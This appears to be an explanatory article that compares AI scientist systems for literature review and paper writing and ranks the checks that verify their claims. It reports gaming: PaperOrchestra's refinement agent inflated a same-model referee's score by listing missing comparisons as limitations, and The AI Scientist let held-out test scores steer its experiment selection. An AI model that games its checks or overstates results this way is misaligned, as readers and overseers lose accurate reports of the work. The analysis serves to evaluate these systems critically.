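# Comparing AI scientist systems: what each one produces and what checks its work

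## What an AI scientist system is, and the questions to ask of each

An AI scientist system is a program that runs on a large language model and carries out part or all of a research project, choosing its own next steps in at least one stage. Some systems write literature reviews or whole papers. Others search for better computer programs, prove theorems, propose treatments for a disease or direct laboratory robots. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the ambition to automate research back to DENDRAL, a Stanford program of the 1960s and 1970s that inferred molecular structures from mass-spectrometry data. King's own robot Adam, built later, formed hypotheses about yeast genes, ran experiments to decide between them and used the results to revise the probability of each hypothesis.

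Researchers disagree about how much a system must do to count as an AI scientist. *Autonomous Research Agents*, an August 2026 survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, includes any language-model system that carries out at least one stage of research and chooses the next action within that stage itself. This definition covers a program that only generates ideas, but not a chatbot that a researcher prompts step by step. King requires a single machine to have scientific knowledge, form hypotheses, design and run experiments, interpret the results and revise its hypotheses. By that standard, many current systems are assistants or workflow software, and writing a paper does not qualify a system. The broader definition is more useful for comparing checks, because a system that only reviews literature can mislead its readers as badly as one that runs a laboratory.

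### How such a system runs

The base model is a language model that takes in text and returns text. An ordinary program, the controller, sends it the task, a description of the available tools and the notes from earlier steps. The model's reply may include a request to use a tool, for example to search a database of papers or run code in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). The controller runs the tool and sends back the result, and the model chooses the next step. An agent is a base model working through this cycle on its own task. The cycle repeats until a stage of the project is done, and then the controller starts the next stage. *The Agentic Scientist* (Ha, 2026) gives one sequence of stages: drafting the task, generating ideas, planning, running experiments in a sandbox, collecting the results, adding comparison methods, doing further analysis and writing the report. The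 controller in that system manages several agents in parallel and checks each stage's work against a rubric, a written list of requirements.

Stored notes matter because a long project accumulates rejected ideas, failed runs, caveats and referees' comments. *Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation* (Beneventano, Neumarker and colleagues, April 2026), an MIT-led survey, found that many systems keep these as structured records, since otherwise sections become inconsistent and earlier constraints are lost. Ha's ablations (runs that leave out one component to see what it contributed) also suggest that reliability depends on the software that coordinates the agents as well as on the base model, so knowing the base model isn't enough to understand a system.

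### The trouble with "multi-agent" and "end-to-end"

Developers often introduce their systems with one or both of these labels. *ScientistTwo* (Pfister, 2026) uses both for a Google system that takes a problem from a human expert and returns a paper with working code.

"Multi-agent" describes how programmers divided a system's work. A panel of simulated referees, a pipeline that outlines and drafts a survey article, and a loop that runs experiments and writes them up may each consist of several agents. They produce different things and fail in different ways, which is why Beneventano and colleagues call agent count a weak descriptor. They say dividing the work helps at a real bottleneck, such as the step from collecting sources to drafting. Elsewhere, extra agents mostly add handovers where information can get lost. More agents also do not necessarily mean more checks, because five roles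 that share one base model can share its mistakes.

"End-to-end" has a different fault, which is that the start and end points vary between systems. ScientistTwo starts from a problem someone else has chosen. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) applies the label to The AI Scientist, which comes up with its own research ideas, though one of its two modes builds on code templates that people wrote. More seriously, a system can be end-to-end without having a dependable check at any stage. A program that does one task with a strict check may deserve more trust than a program that does eight without one.

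Beneventano and colleagues sort systems along three other dimensions:

- **Stages covered.** Their map has ten, from finding literature to looking after a paper once it is out. A system's place on the map is a position and carries no grade, so a tool for revising drafts is no lesser version of a tool that runs experiments.
- **Artifact.** This is the scholarly object for which the system is answerable: a section with citations, a literature review, a full paper, or a review or revision of somebody's draft.
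- **Verification regime.** This is whatever finally decides whether the main claims stand. In formal mathematics a proof assistant decides, meaning software such as Lean that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows. In computational work the decision comes from running code on data. In much of physical science it comes from simulators and instruments, whose readings stand in for the conclusion of interest. In biology and medicine it often has to come from new experiments or patient studies outside the system's reach.

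The regime depends on the claim much more than on the department. A computational biologist's claim about an existing dataset belongs in the running-code regime, while a claim that a compound works in patients does not. Regime is the only one of the three dimensions that the usual labels leave out entirely.

### Output, substrate and verification loop

The MIT-led survey covers only systems whose main product is a manuscript. The definition has to be slightly broader to include systems that produce programs, proofs or laboratory measurements.

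The *output* is the main thing a system produces and is judged on, such as a paper, program, proof, hypothesis or measurement. The *substrate* is what the system can act on: text, a code sandbox, a proof language, existing datasets or laboratory instruments. Two systems can have the same output and different substrates. For example, one system might write a machine-learning paper from a researcher's notes, while another runs the experiments and then writes a similar paper. Only the second can discover that an accuracy figure is wrong.

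A *verification loop* is a check whose result returns to the system and changes what it does next. A small example is a model reading the error message when code crashes and rewriting the faulty line. A *final check* happens once, after the work is finished, so its result doesn't change what the system does. Ding and colleagues illustrate the difference with two materials systems that both involve physical experiments. In ChatBattery, laboratory synthesis confirms a candidate that the system has already proposed. CAMEO, which predates language-model agents, uses each measurement to choose the next experiment.

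A check inside the loop improves the work, but the system also optimizes for the check itself. If a system keeps the drafts that its own reviewer scores highly, it will produce more of whatever raises those scores, perhaps confident phrasing. A final check avoids this only if its results don't influence the loop, and developers can miss it when they do. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) reports this problem in two open-source systems. In machine learning, researchers hold back a test set for one last measurement, so using test scores to choose among methods defeats its purpose. Luo and colleagues took sets of five candidate experiments, ranked by their scores on the other data, and reversed the test scores so that the best candidate had the worst one. A selection step that ignored the test set would have made the same choices as before. The second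 version of The AI Scientist never picked the lowest-ranked candidate in 200 trials before the reversal, but picked it 49 percent of the time afterward. Test scores that have influenced selection in this way overstate how well a method will do on new data.

A check is *independent* if its verdict does not depend on the judgement of the system being checked. Such a check can run inside the loop or after it. For example, Lean can reject a proof step inside the loop, and re-running the finished code gives a number that does not depend on any model's opinion of the paper. ScientistTwo's simulated exchange between referees and authors also runs inside its loop, but it is not independent, because the system's own agents supply the verdict.

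### Eight kinds of check, from strongest to weakest

Ding and colleagues rank checks on an eight-step ladder by soundness (whether passing the check means the claim is true) and resistance to gaming (whether a system can pass without being right). In the last column below, we work out how a wrong claim might get through at each step.

| Step | Check | Typical use | How a wrong claim can still pass |
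|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proof assistant | Theorem proving | The formal statement differs from the theorem people had in mind |
| 2 | Running code or tests against known answers | Coding agents | The result holds on the tested cases and fails on others |
| 3 | Physical measurement or simulator | Self-driving laboratories | The instruments cannot detect the feature that matters |
| 4 | Comparison with cited sources | Literature synthesis | The source is real, but the conclusion does not follow from it |
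| 5 | Learned or stand-in score | Loops that rerun to improve a metric | The score rises while the thing it stands for does not |
| 6 | Human expert's judgement | Human–AI collaboration | A persuasive text misleads the expert |
| 7 | Agreement between agents, or logs | Multi-agent frameworks | The agents share an error, or nobody judges the logged steps |
| 8 | A model's own judgement | Language models as judges | The model favours long answers or its own writing |

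The top and bottom of this order are hard to dispute. A proof assistant rejects a bad proof however persuasively it is written, whereas a model grading its own work can easily repeat its original error. The middle is more debatable, because an expert who reads a protocol closely may catch a flaw that comparing citations would miss, yet expert review ranks two steps lower. Ding and colleagues put automatic checks above human ones because the system under test has less influence over them. The order is therefore best read as ranking checks by how hard they are to fool, rather than by how much a reader learns from them.

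The ladder also ranks checks rather than whole systems. When a program proves theorems, the proof gets the strongest possible check, but often the only check on whether the formal statement captures the original conjecture is a model's assessment. When an agent schedules telescope observations, the follow-up observation tests its scheduling, but nothing in the loop tests its reading of the spectrum. Ding and colleagues warn that the best-checked part of an output tends to make the rest seem more credible. That seems right, and it is a reason to distrust any single grade for a whole system.

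### Why critique is not verification

Many systems include an agent that criticises drafts, and many developers report scores from an *automated reviewer*, a language model that scores papers as a conference referee would. Both produce *critique*, meaning comments that a person or model makes on a text without going back to the data, code, proofs or experiments. Critique can show that a claim lacks support or contradicts another section. But as Beneventano and colleagues argue, it cannot establish whether the experiment ran as described or whether the statistics are valid, and a better model does not remove this limit, because the missing information is not in the text.

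Even when the text contains the flaw, models have been poor judges. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,099 research proposals, without their results, from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They then asked 12 language models, the newest from early 2026, whether the planned experiments could test the hypothesis. On average the models approved 74 percent of the proposals whose papers had received low soundness scores from the conference referees. A sterner prompt cut that to 19.9 percent, but it also cut the share of good proposals the models recognised from 91.8 to 36.2 percent, and GPT-5.4 rejected every good one. Because the referees had read the full papers, including the results, they may have marked down faults that no proposal would show. Ho and colleagues therefore collected verdicts on 327 proposals from machine-learning researchers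 who saw only what the models saw. Measured against those verdicts, the rate of wrong approvals was still 64.8 percent. Later models may do better, but a model is a weak check if its verdicts change this much with the wording of the prompt.

Luo and colleagues measured how much access to logs and code helps a language model find faults in research. They built sets of research projects in which half contained a known fault, such as test data leaking into training, and asked the model to find the faulty ones. Given only the paper, it was right 51 percent of the time, which is about chance. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74 percent of the time, but it still flagged 30 percent of the sound projects as faulty. Reading the logs and code is also a weaker check than running the code. Most developers now publish code, but far fewer publish execution traces. A larger experiment from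 this autumn, in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote and reviewed studies for twelve weeks, is consistent with these results. According to Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, the agents were reliable checkers when they ran the code.

ScientistTwo's papers were checked through both critique and verification. Nam, Yoon, Pfister and colleagues report on the *ScientistTwo* project page that two automated reviewers gave the papers average ratings of 7.5 and 5.7 out of 10, above the averages for accepted papers at two leading conferences. They also report an audit that re-ran the released code to confirm each reported number and looked up all 1,814 references, finding no *hallucinated references*, which are entries that match no real publication. The audit is much more useful to anyone who wants to build on the results, because it is evidence that particular statements in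 the papers are correct, while the ratings are evidence that the papers resemble good papers.

### Matching the check to the claim

Even a strong check is no help to a claim of the wrong kind. Take an invented paper. A system with access to the records of 4,000 hospital patients writes about a blood-pressure drug, and the paper contains these three claims:

- a citation claim: an earlier trial found that the drug does not affect blood sugar;
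- a numerical claim: in the 4,000 records, patients on the drug had kidney failure 18 percent less often than the others;
- a causal claim: the drug protects the kidneys.

To check the citation claim, someone has to find the trial and read it, because a real paper can report something other than what it is cited for. Re-running the analysis on the same records checks the numerical claim, provided the code counts what the sentence describes. Neither check tests the causal claim. Doctors may have given the drug mainly to healthier patients, in which case the 18 percent could be correct even if the drug does nothing for kidneys. Finding out whether the drug works takes new evidence, ideally from a trial that assigns it at random. If the records cannot settle the question, a good system should report that.

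An automated reviewer could score this paper highly for being clear and well referenced, and an audit could confirm every reference and figure, but the claim in the abstract that a doctor would act on would still be untested. Beneventano and colleagues regard this as the most serious kind of error in systems that write papers: the paper claims more than the system's strongest available check can support.

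The matching check also varies greatly in cost. In mathematics and program search it costs almost nothing and often takes moments, so a system can generate huge numbers of candidates and keep those that pass. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, credits this method with better bounds on problems that had been open for decades, and notes that each test in biomedicine is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A biology system may therefore have weaker checks than a mathematics system even if it is just as well designed.

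For any AI scientist system, then, these are the things to find out:

1. What is the output, and what kinds of claim does it contain?
2. What is the substrate: text alone, or also code, proofs, data or instruments?
3. Which checks steer the system while it works, and which of them are independent of its own judgement?
4. Which checks come after the work is finished, who carries them out, and did any of them already play a part in selecting the result?
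5. For each kind of claim, what does a pass show, and how could a wrong claim have passed as well?

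## Writing assistants that draft papers from supplied material

Some AI scientist systems do only the writing. A researcher supplies an idea, a set of results or an existing draft, and the system turns it into a paper or improves it. Because these systems work mostly with text, their typical mistakes are statements that don't match the supplied material and citations that don't fit. Researchers have counted such mistakes for several systems, including widely used tools.

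### From notes to manuscript: PaperOrchestra

Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *PaperOrchestra*, describe a Google system that turns rough notes into a machine-learning paper in LaTeX, the typesetting language of most papers in the field. The user provides an idea summary, which explains the method without its results, and an experimental log with the set-up, the raw numbers and any observations. The system also needs the conference's template and guidelines. It then works in five steps:

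1. An outline agent plans the figures, the literature searches and the content of each section.
2. A plotting agent draws the figures, and a model that can read images criticises them until they meet the plan.
3. Meanwhile, a literature agent searches the web for relevant papers and looks each one up in Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers. It keeps a paper only if the title closely matches a database entry that has an abstract and predates a cutoff. From these papers it writes the introduction and the related-work section.
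4. A section-writing agent copies numbers from the log into tables and writes everything else.
5. A refinement agent revises the draft in response to a simulated referee. It keeps a revision if the referee's overall score rises, or if the score ties and the component scores do not fall on balance. Otherwise it restores the previous version and stops.

The whole process takes about 40 minutes and 60 to 70 calls to a model.

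Two checks, a database lookup and a simulated referee, guide the text. The lookup is independent of the system's judgement, but it shows only that a cited paper exists, not that it supports the sentence citing it, and the agent reads only abstracts. The simulated referee is not independent, because in the experiments it ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same base model that wrote the paper.

In early tests, the refinement agent exploited this referee by listing missing comparisons as limitations, which raised its score without improving anything else. Song and colleagues responded by forbidding the agent to state any limitation. They also told it to ignore requests for new experiments, because it cannot run any and might invent the results. The rule about experiments is sensible. The ban on limitations stops the gaming but is harder to defend, because if the referee notices a real weakness at this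 stage, the agent can neither fix it nor admit it. The revised paper then reads more smoothly but still has the weakness.

### The 200-paper benchmark

To test the system, Song and colleagues built PaperWritingBench from 200 papers accepted at 2025 conferences, 100 from CVPR (computer vision) and 100 from ICLR. They did not have the original lab notes, so they had Gemini 3.1 Pro reconstruct an idea summary and a log from each published paper, leaving out names and citations. Each system then had to write the paper again. The two baselines were a single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro with all the material, and the writing stage of The AI Scientist's second version, running on the same model. All three systems received the original figures, and the published papers served as a further comparison.

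Eleven AI researchers made 180 side-by-side judgements on 40 of the papers. PaperOrchestra's win rate was 50 to 68 percentage points higher than the baselines' for the introduction and related work, and 14 to 38 points higher for the whole paper. The researchers rated its literature sections at least as good as the published ones in 43 percent of comparisons, but the published papers did better on overall quality.

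Language models acting as judges gave much larger margins than the human judges did, at 88 to 99 points for the literature sections. Their verdicts on those sections correlated only weakly with the human ones (0.28 for GPT-5 and 0.09 for Gemini). Song and colleagues found that, where the two disagreed, the models favored visible structure, such as bulleted groups of papers, while the human judges preferred dense factual prose. The human margins are therefore more reliable.

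Much of PaperOrchestra's advantage seems to come from its literature search. Its drafts cited an average of 46 to 48 papers, compared with 10 to 14 for the baselines and 59 for the published papers. But it found only 54 to 65 percent of the references that a model classified as essential, and about 16 percent of the other references.

The benchmark also makes the task easier than it would be in a laboratory, because a log reconstructed from a finished paper contains the results the researchers chose to publish, in a consistent form. Real notes contain abandoned runs and numbers that disagree, and deciding what to do with them is a large part of writing a paper. None of these ratings measures how many false statements a draft contains, either.

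### Counting false statements

*Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2026) counted the contradictions between agent-written papers and the originals. Two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, each wrote new versions of 51 recent papers from a short overview of the research, the original figures, tables and bibliography, and the code where it was available. A model then extracted the factual claims from each new paper and compared them with the original, and a second agent rechecked every apparent contradiction. The table shows only serious contradictions, such as wrong numbers or a wrong description of the method.

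| Agent and base model | Presentation score (1–5) | Serious contradictions per paper | Citations absent from the supplied bibliography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5 | 3.26 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 3.59 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4 | 3.49 | 12.0 | 3.5 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 3.86 | 10.4 | 0.2 |
| Claude Code team of agents, Sonnet 4.6 | 3.82 | 9.8 | 0.2 |

Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 covered the content of the original papers best, but contradicted them about ten times per paper. Its drafts were better presented than those from Codex with GPT-5.4, but Codex made less than a third as many serious errors. Using a team of agents barely helped. Most of the errors were in the methods and experiments sections, where readers are least able to spot them without the original data.

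Miyai and colleagues checked 97 of the flagged contradictions by hand and confirmed 96 percent of them. They did not search for errors the procedure missed, so the true counts may be higher. On the other hand, the newest models tested date from early 2026, and the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 was large.

In a further test on 12 of the papers, lengthening the overview from about 460 words to about 1,500 reduced Sonnet 4.6's serious contradictions from 9.8 per paper to 2.3. This suggests that many of the errors arose because the model filled gaps in the short overview with plausible details. Fuller notes are therefore an easy way to reduce errors, although two serious errors would still be embarrassing in a published paper.

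### Finding citations while writing: ScholarCopilot

In that test, the agents started with the correct bibliography. When language models have to find references themselves, they often invent them. According to *sciwrite-lint* (2026), Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models and found rates of hallucinated references from 14 percent for DeepSeek to 95 percent for Hunyuan. A reference can also point to a real paper but get details wrong, such as the year or the link. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) treats this as a second kind of hallucination. Biomedicine has the same problem, judging by the main finding of *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026).

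*ScholarCopilot* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tackles this by searching for citations as it writes. It is a small language model trained on 500,000 computer-science papers. Whenever a citation belongs in the text, the model pauses after producing a special marker and a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the passage needs. The software compares this vector with those of 670,000 papers, inserts the content of the closest matches into the model's input, and lets the model continue.

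Training combines the usual penalty for predicting the next word badly with a penalty for pointing at the wrong paper:

$$L_r = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,d^+)}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,d^+)} + \sum_{d^-} e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,d^-)}}$$

$q$ is the marker's vector, $d^+$ is the vector of a paper that the original text cited at that point, each $d^-$ is the vector of another paper, and sim measures how closely two vectors align. The penalty shrinks as $q$ aligns more closely with $d^+$ and less closely with the $d^-$ vectors.

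In a test on 1,000 unseen papers, the system ranked the original citation first in 40.1 percent of cases and among its top ten suggestions in 64.8 percent. The better of two standard search methods ranked it first in 15 percent. Some of the misses may be harmless, because several papers can often support the same sentence.

Every suggestion comes from a database, which largely rules out hallucinated references, but a real paper may still not support the claim it is cited for. People make this mistake too. *sciwrite-lint* cites a review of 15 studies in which 14.5 percent of quotations from sources were wrong, mostly in serious ways. Retrieval helps only a little with this problem. When Wang and colleagues let the model cite papers without seeing their content, GPT-4o's rating of the model's academic rigour fell from 2.87 to 2.58 out of 5, and the model described the cited work more vaguely.

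### Editing an existing draft: PaperDebugger

*PaperDebugger* (Hou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension for Overleaf, an online LaTeX editor. The writer selects a passage and asks for a critique or a rewrite. Several agents prepare a suggestion, and the extension shows the old and new wording side by side. The draft doesn't change until the writer accepts the suggestion. Other agents search for related papers or compare the draft with one of them.

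In this design, a person judges every edit. PaperOrchestra's refinement agent instead returns the complete text after each round, so an unwanted change far from the problem can go unnoticed. That risk appears to be real. *sciwrite-lint* reports that Laban and colleagues (2026) passed long documents through chains of edits by leading models, which corrupted 25 percent of the content on average. The errors were sparse but severe, and they built up from round to round. The test covered 52 kinds of document, so the figure may not apply to scientific papers.

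How well PaperDebugger's users catch bad suggestions is unknown. Hou and colleagues report 732 monthly active users, 4,593 views of a before-and-after comparison and 2,697 accepted edits, but no error rates. The counts suggest that people look at the comparisons, but they don't show whether an accepted edit altered a claim.

OpenAI's *Prism* is a free LaTeX editor with ChatGPT and Codex built in. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Prism*, the model works with the whole paper as context, including its equations and references. Miyai and colleagues tested Codex outside Prism with a deliberately simple set-up, so their count of three to ten contradictions per paper is only a rough guide to how many a Prism user would see.

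### data-to-paper: from each number back to the code

*Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) describes data-to-paper, a system that starts from a dataset and its description instead of finished results. It proposes a hypothesis (unless the user supplies the research goal), writes and runs the analysis code, makes the tables and writes the paper. The system checks the code against fixed rules before, during and after each run and sends any problems back to the model. A second model then reviews the code and its output.

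The most distinctive feature is the set of links behind each number. Take an invented example from a health survey: the paper states that people who exercise have 0.74 times the odds of diabetes. A reader can follow the figure back through four links:

1. Clicking on 0.74 opens a note with the formula exp(−0.30) and an explanation that it converts a regression coefficient into an odds ratio.
2. The −0.30 in the formula leads to a cell in a table.
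3. The table leads to the output file that supplied its values.
4. The output file leads to the lines of code that fitted the regression.

The software requires a link for every number in the results section and checks that the number matches the value it links to. If the model typed −0.03 for −0.30, the software would reject the text. The software also calculates 0.74 from the formula, so the model can't get the arithmetic wrong. When a value is missing, the model must write a placeholder, and the software then abandons the whole run. This strictly guards against the gap-filling that Miyai and colleagues observed.

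If the regression left out age, 0.74 would exaggerate the benefit of exercise, because older people exercise less and have diabetes more often. Every link would still be intact, as it would be if the paper used the wrong statistical test or described the association as a cause. The links make such errors easier to find because they lead to the code, but somebody has to read it and know what is missing.

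Ifargan and colleagues checked the finished papers by hand, with these results when the system ran on its own:

| Task | Papers | Papers with serious errors |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question about one of two public datasets | 10 | 2 |
| Repeat a published study of newborns' treatment before and after a guideline change | 10 | 2 with errors of interpretation, 1 of which changed the overall conclusion |
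| Predict breathing-tube depth in children, comparing only a few models | 10 per version | 10–20% |
| The same task with all the models in the published study | 10 | 90% |

The change from the third row to the fourth is striking because the two goals differ only in how many models the system has to compare. Harder tasks also needed more rounds of code correction, so a high number of rounds could serve as a warning sign. Human feedback helped a lot. With two or three short comments per run, the system produced accurate papers in all three attempts at the hardest task.

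Links would not have revealed the errors in the first row. Those ten papers came from a version without links, but all their tables already matched the analysis. One paper misread a correct result, and another used a faulty analysis to connect party affiliation with Twitter activity in the US Congress.

These rates come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a current base model would probably do much better. But they may overstate how well the system worked at the time, because the researchers had refined the task descriptions in pilot runs, and vaguer descriptions led to more errors.

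### Unsound experiments

None of these systems can detect whether the experiments behind the material were sound. PaperOrchestra instructs its refinement agent to treat the log as the "Ground Truth for all data and metrics". If test data leaked into training and inflated an accuracy figure, the agent would keep that figure. Miyai and colleagues' method would also count the resulting sentence as correct, because it matches the original paper.

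An automated reviewer cannot replace a check of the experiments themselves. On the ICLR papers in PaperWritingBench, one gave average soundness scores of 2.76 out of 4 to the published versions, 2.12 to PaperOrchestra's versions and 1.76 to the single-call versions, although all three described the same experiments. Some of the difference may reflect details lost from the reconstructed logs, and the rest comes from the writing.

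data-to-paper can at least rerun its analysis, but it too takes the dataset and its description on trust. If someone has swapped the codes for "yes" and "no" in the diabetes column, the system will report the opposite of the truth with every link in order. Beneventano and colleagues conclude that papers written from supplied material call for an audit of the material itself and, where necessary, validation from outside.

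## Literature-review systems: OpenScholar, PaperQA2 and survey writers

A literature-review system starts with only a question or a topic, finds the papers itself and produces a summary with citations, whereas the writing assistants in the previous section work from material a researcher supplies.

A literature-review system works from published text, so it cannot produce new evidence. It may detect that two papers disagree, but it can't run the experiment that would settle the disagreement, and it can easily repeat a mistake that is common in the literature. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, had AI tools summarise 102 articles on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. One summary described the plume as a warm, moist layer, a mistake that also appears in several of the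 articles. In the original definition, the plume is warm, dry air above a moist layer.

### How OpenScholar answers a question

Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, describe a system that answers research questions at length, with citations, from a store of 45 million open-access papers. It works in five steps:

1. Search. The software has cut the papers into passages of 250 words and turned each passage into a vector. It does the same with the question and takes the 100 passages whose vectors are closest. It adds results from a keyword search of Semantic Scholar and from a web search.
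2. Rank. A second model reads the question together with each passage and scores the passage's relevance. The system also takes citation counts into account and keeps at most three passages per paper. For questions that need several papers, the ten best passages go to the language model.
3. Draft. The language model writes an answer in which every citation points to one of those passages.
4. Revise. The same model writes up to three comments on its draft, for example that the answer covers only one type of experiment. If something is missing, it also writes a new search query, and the system fetches more passages. The model then revises the answer, one comment at a time.
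5. Check the citations. The model looks for claims that need a source and adds citations where they are missing.

The last step adds missing citations rather than independently checking the claims, so a poorly supported claim may end up with a source that only roughly fits.

Asai and colleagues removed the steps one at a time to see what each contributes. They measured citation F1, which combines the share of statements that have a supporting citation with the share of citations that support their statement. With GPT-4o as the language model, the full system scored 39.5 out of 100 on computer-science questions. It scored 22.9 without the ranking step, 31.0 without the comments and 30.6 without the citation check, so choosing the right passages mattered more than criticising the draft afterward. A small model that the team trained for the task scored slightly higher without the comments. The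 scores look low partly because a sentence with no citation of its own counts as unsupported even if the next sentence cites the source.

According to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026), OpenScholar led to the report writer in Asta, the institute's research assistant, and to DR Tulu, which searches in several rounds.

### How PaperQA2 differs

Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, describe PaperQA2, built at the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse. OpenScholar follows a fixed sequence, whereas PaperQA2's model chooses among four tools and can return to any of them:

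- Paper Search turns the request into keywords, finds papers and splits them into chunks.
- Gather Evidence picks the 30 chunks whose vectors best match the question. A language model then summarises what each chunk contributes to the answer and scores its relevance.
- Citation Traversal adds papers that cite the useful ones or that the useful ones cite.
- Generate Answer writes a response from the highest-scoring summaries.

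If a search turns up few relevant papers, the agent can try other keywords. A version with a fixed order of steps answered significantly fewer questions correctly.

The summaries let the system use far more text than would fit usefully into one prompt, but the answer then depends on a model's paraphrases of the sources, so the model has to be good enough. When Skarlinski and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama 3 to write the summaries, accuracy fell below that of a version with no summaries.

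### Survey writers plan a whole document

A survey article has to divide up a field, avoid repetition and use terms consistently across dozens of sections. Survey-writing systems therefore plan the article first, since answering one question at a time doesn't achieve this. Beneventano and colleagues treat AutoSurvey as the baseline for these systems. AutoSurvey retrieves papers, writes the outline in a single step, drafts the subsections in parallel and then refines the text.

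Drafting subsections in parallel makes it hard for each one to take account of the others, so the text is typically coherent locally but inconsistent as a whole. Later systems address this. SurveyForge derives rules for outlines from human-written surveys and gives its search agent a memory. SurveyX sorts the key information from the papers into a tree before writing. SurveyGen-I adjusts its plan as it writes and keeps a memory of the text so far. ARISE revises its text against a rubric in rounds modelled on peer review.

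The plan also introduces a kind of error that short answers don't have. An outline can misrepresent the field by giving a fringe theory its own chapter or by presenting two rival methods as successive stages of progress. A citation check doesn't catch this because headings have no citations.

### Four questions about each citation

A reader who relies on a summary with citations needs to know whether each source exists, supports the sentence that cites it, and is the right source for the purpose, and whether the summary shows where sources disagree. The systems check these things to very different degrees.

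| Question | OpenScholar | PaperQA2 | Survey writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Yes, citations point to retrieved passages | Yes, answers draw on retrieved papers | Largely, since they write from retrieved papers |
| Does it support the sentence? | The writing model checks its own citations | A model summarises and scores passages before the writing | Some revise in response to a model's comments |
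| Is it the right source? | Partly, through relevance scores and citation counts | Partly, through relevance scores, citation counts, journals and links between papers | Partly, through the relevance of retrieved papers |
| Does the text show disagreement? | Only if the model's comments happen to raise it | Not when it answers a question, though a separate system looks for contradictions | No known dedicated check |

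Only the existence of the source gets an independent check.

A real dispute from Skarlinski and colleagues' paper shows how much can go wrong after that. It concerns LEF1, a gene that is active in many colorectal tumours. In 2010, Kriegl and colleagues reported that patients whose tumours had more of the LEF1 protein lived longer. A year later, Lin and colleagues reported the opposite, along with a link to liver metastases, and further studies have supported them. Suppose a system now writes this invented sentence and cites both papers:

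> LEF1 expression is an indicator of prognosis in colorectal cancer.

Both papers exist, and both support the sentence because each found an association with survival. They are also reasonable sources, since they measured the protein in tumour tissue from patients. But the reader will assume that they agree, when one linked a high LEF1 level to longer survival and the other linked it to shorter survival. Checking each citation separately would find nothing wrong. If the system had cited only the 2010 paper and written that LEF1 indicates longer survival, every citation would still have passed, but the summary would have been worse because it omitted the conflicting result.

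### Comparisons with human experts

To test OpenScholar, Asai and colleagues built ScholarQABench, a set of 2,967 questions from experts in computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine. Researchers also wrote answers to 108 of the questions, taking 56 minutes per answer on average. Sixteen experts compared these answers with the systems' answers. They preferred OpenScholar's answers in 70 percent of cases when it ran on GPT-4o and in 51 percent when it ran on the small model. They preferred the answers of GPT-4o without search in 32 percent.

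OpenScholar's answers were at least twice as long as the human-written ones, which could have swayed the judges. However, when the team cut 50 of them to about 330 words, experts still preferred them or called a tie in 75 percent of cases. A bigger limitation is that the judges spent only about five minutes on each comparison, too little time to open many of the cited papers. In a sample of their written explanations, 29 percent mentioned coverage and 9 percent mentioned citations. The win rates are therefore good evidence that experts found the answers thorough and useful, but much weaker evidence that the answers were right.

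*Nature* published the OpenScholar work in February 2026. Nature Asia's press release *Computer science* (2026) reports that OpenScholar beat GPT-4o by 6.1 percent and PaperQA2 by 5.5 percent in correctness. Asai and colleagues had to run PaperQA2 without paywalled papers, which may have hurt its performance.

Skarlinski and colleagues used PaperQA2 to build WikiCrow, which writes encyclopedia articles about human genes by answering a fixed list of questions on structure, function, interactions and clinical significance. Experts graded individual statements from 240 WikiCrow articles and the matching Wikipedia articles without knowing which source each came from.

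| Graded statements | WikiCrow | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Cited and supported | 83.0% | 61.5% |
| Cited but not supported | 13.5% | 24.9% |
| No citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |

This is good evidence that WikiCrow supports its sentences better than Wikipedia's volunteers do in articles on the same genes, but not that it beats a specialist's review. Grading separate statements also can't show what an article left out.

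The "superhuman" in the paper's title also needs qualifying. On 248 multiple-choice questions, each answerable from the body of a single paper, PaperQA2 was right 85.2 percent of the time when it gave an answer, compared with 73.8 percent for people who had or were studying for a doctorate. But it declined to answer about a fifth of the questions, and over all of them it scored 66.0 percent and the people 67.7 percent. Declining to answer is useful in a research tool, but it accounts for much of PaperQA2's lead on the questions it answered.

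### How far fabrication has fallen

OpenScholar became known partly because Asai and colleagues reported that GPT-4o invented 78 to 90 percent of its citations. Their detailed results give 78.7 percent in computer science and 94.8 percent in biomedicine, against zero for OpenScholar in both fields. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had to list paper titles from memory, whereas OpenScholar could look papers up. Fabrication rates depend heavily on the task. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that Walters and Wilder had earlier tested short literature reviews on 42 topics and found 18 percent of references fabricated for the older GPT-4 and 55 percent for GPT-3.5.

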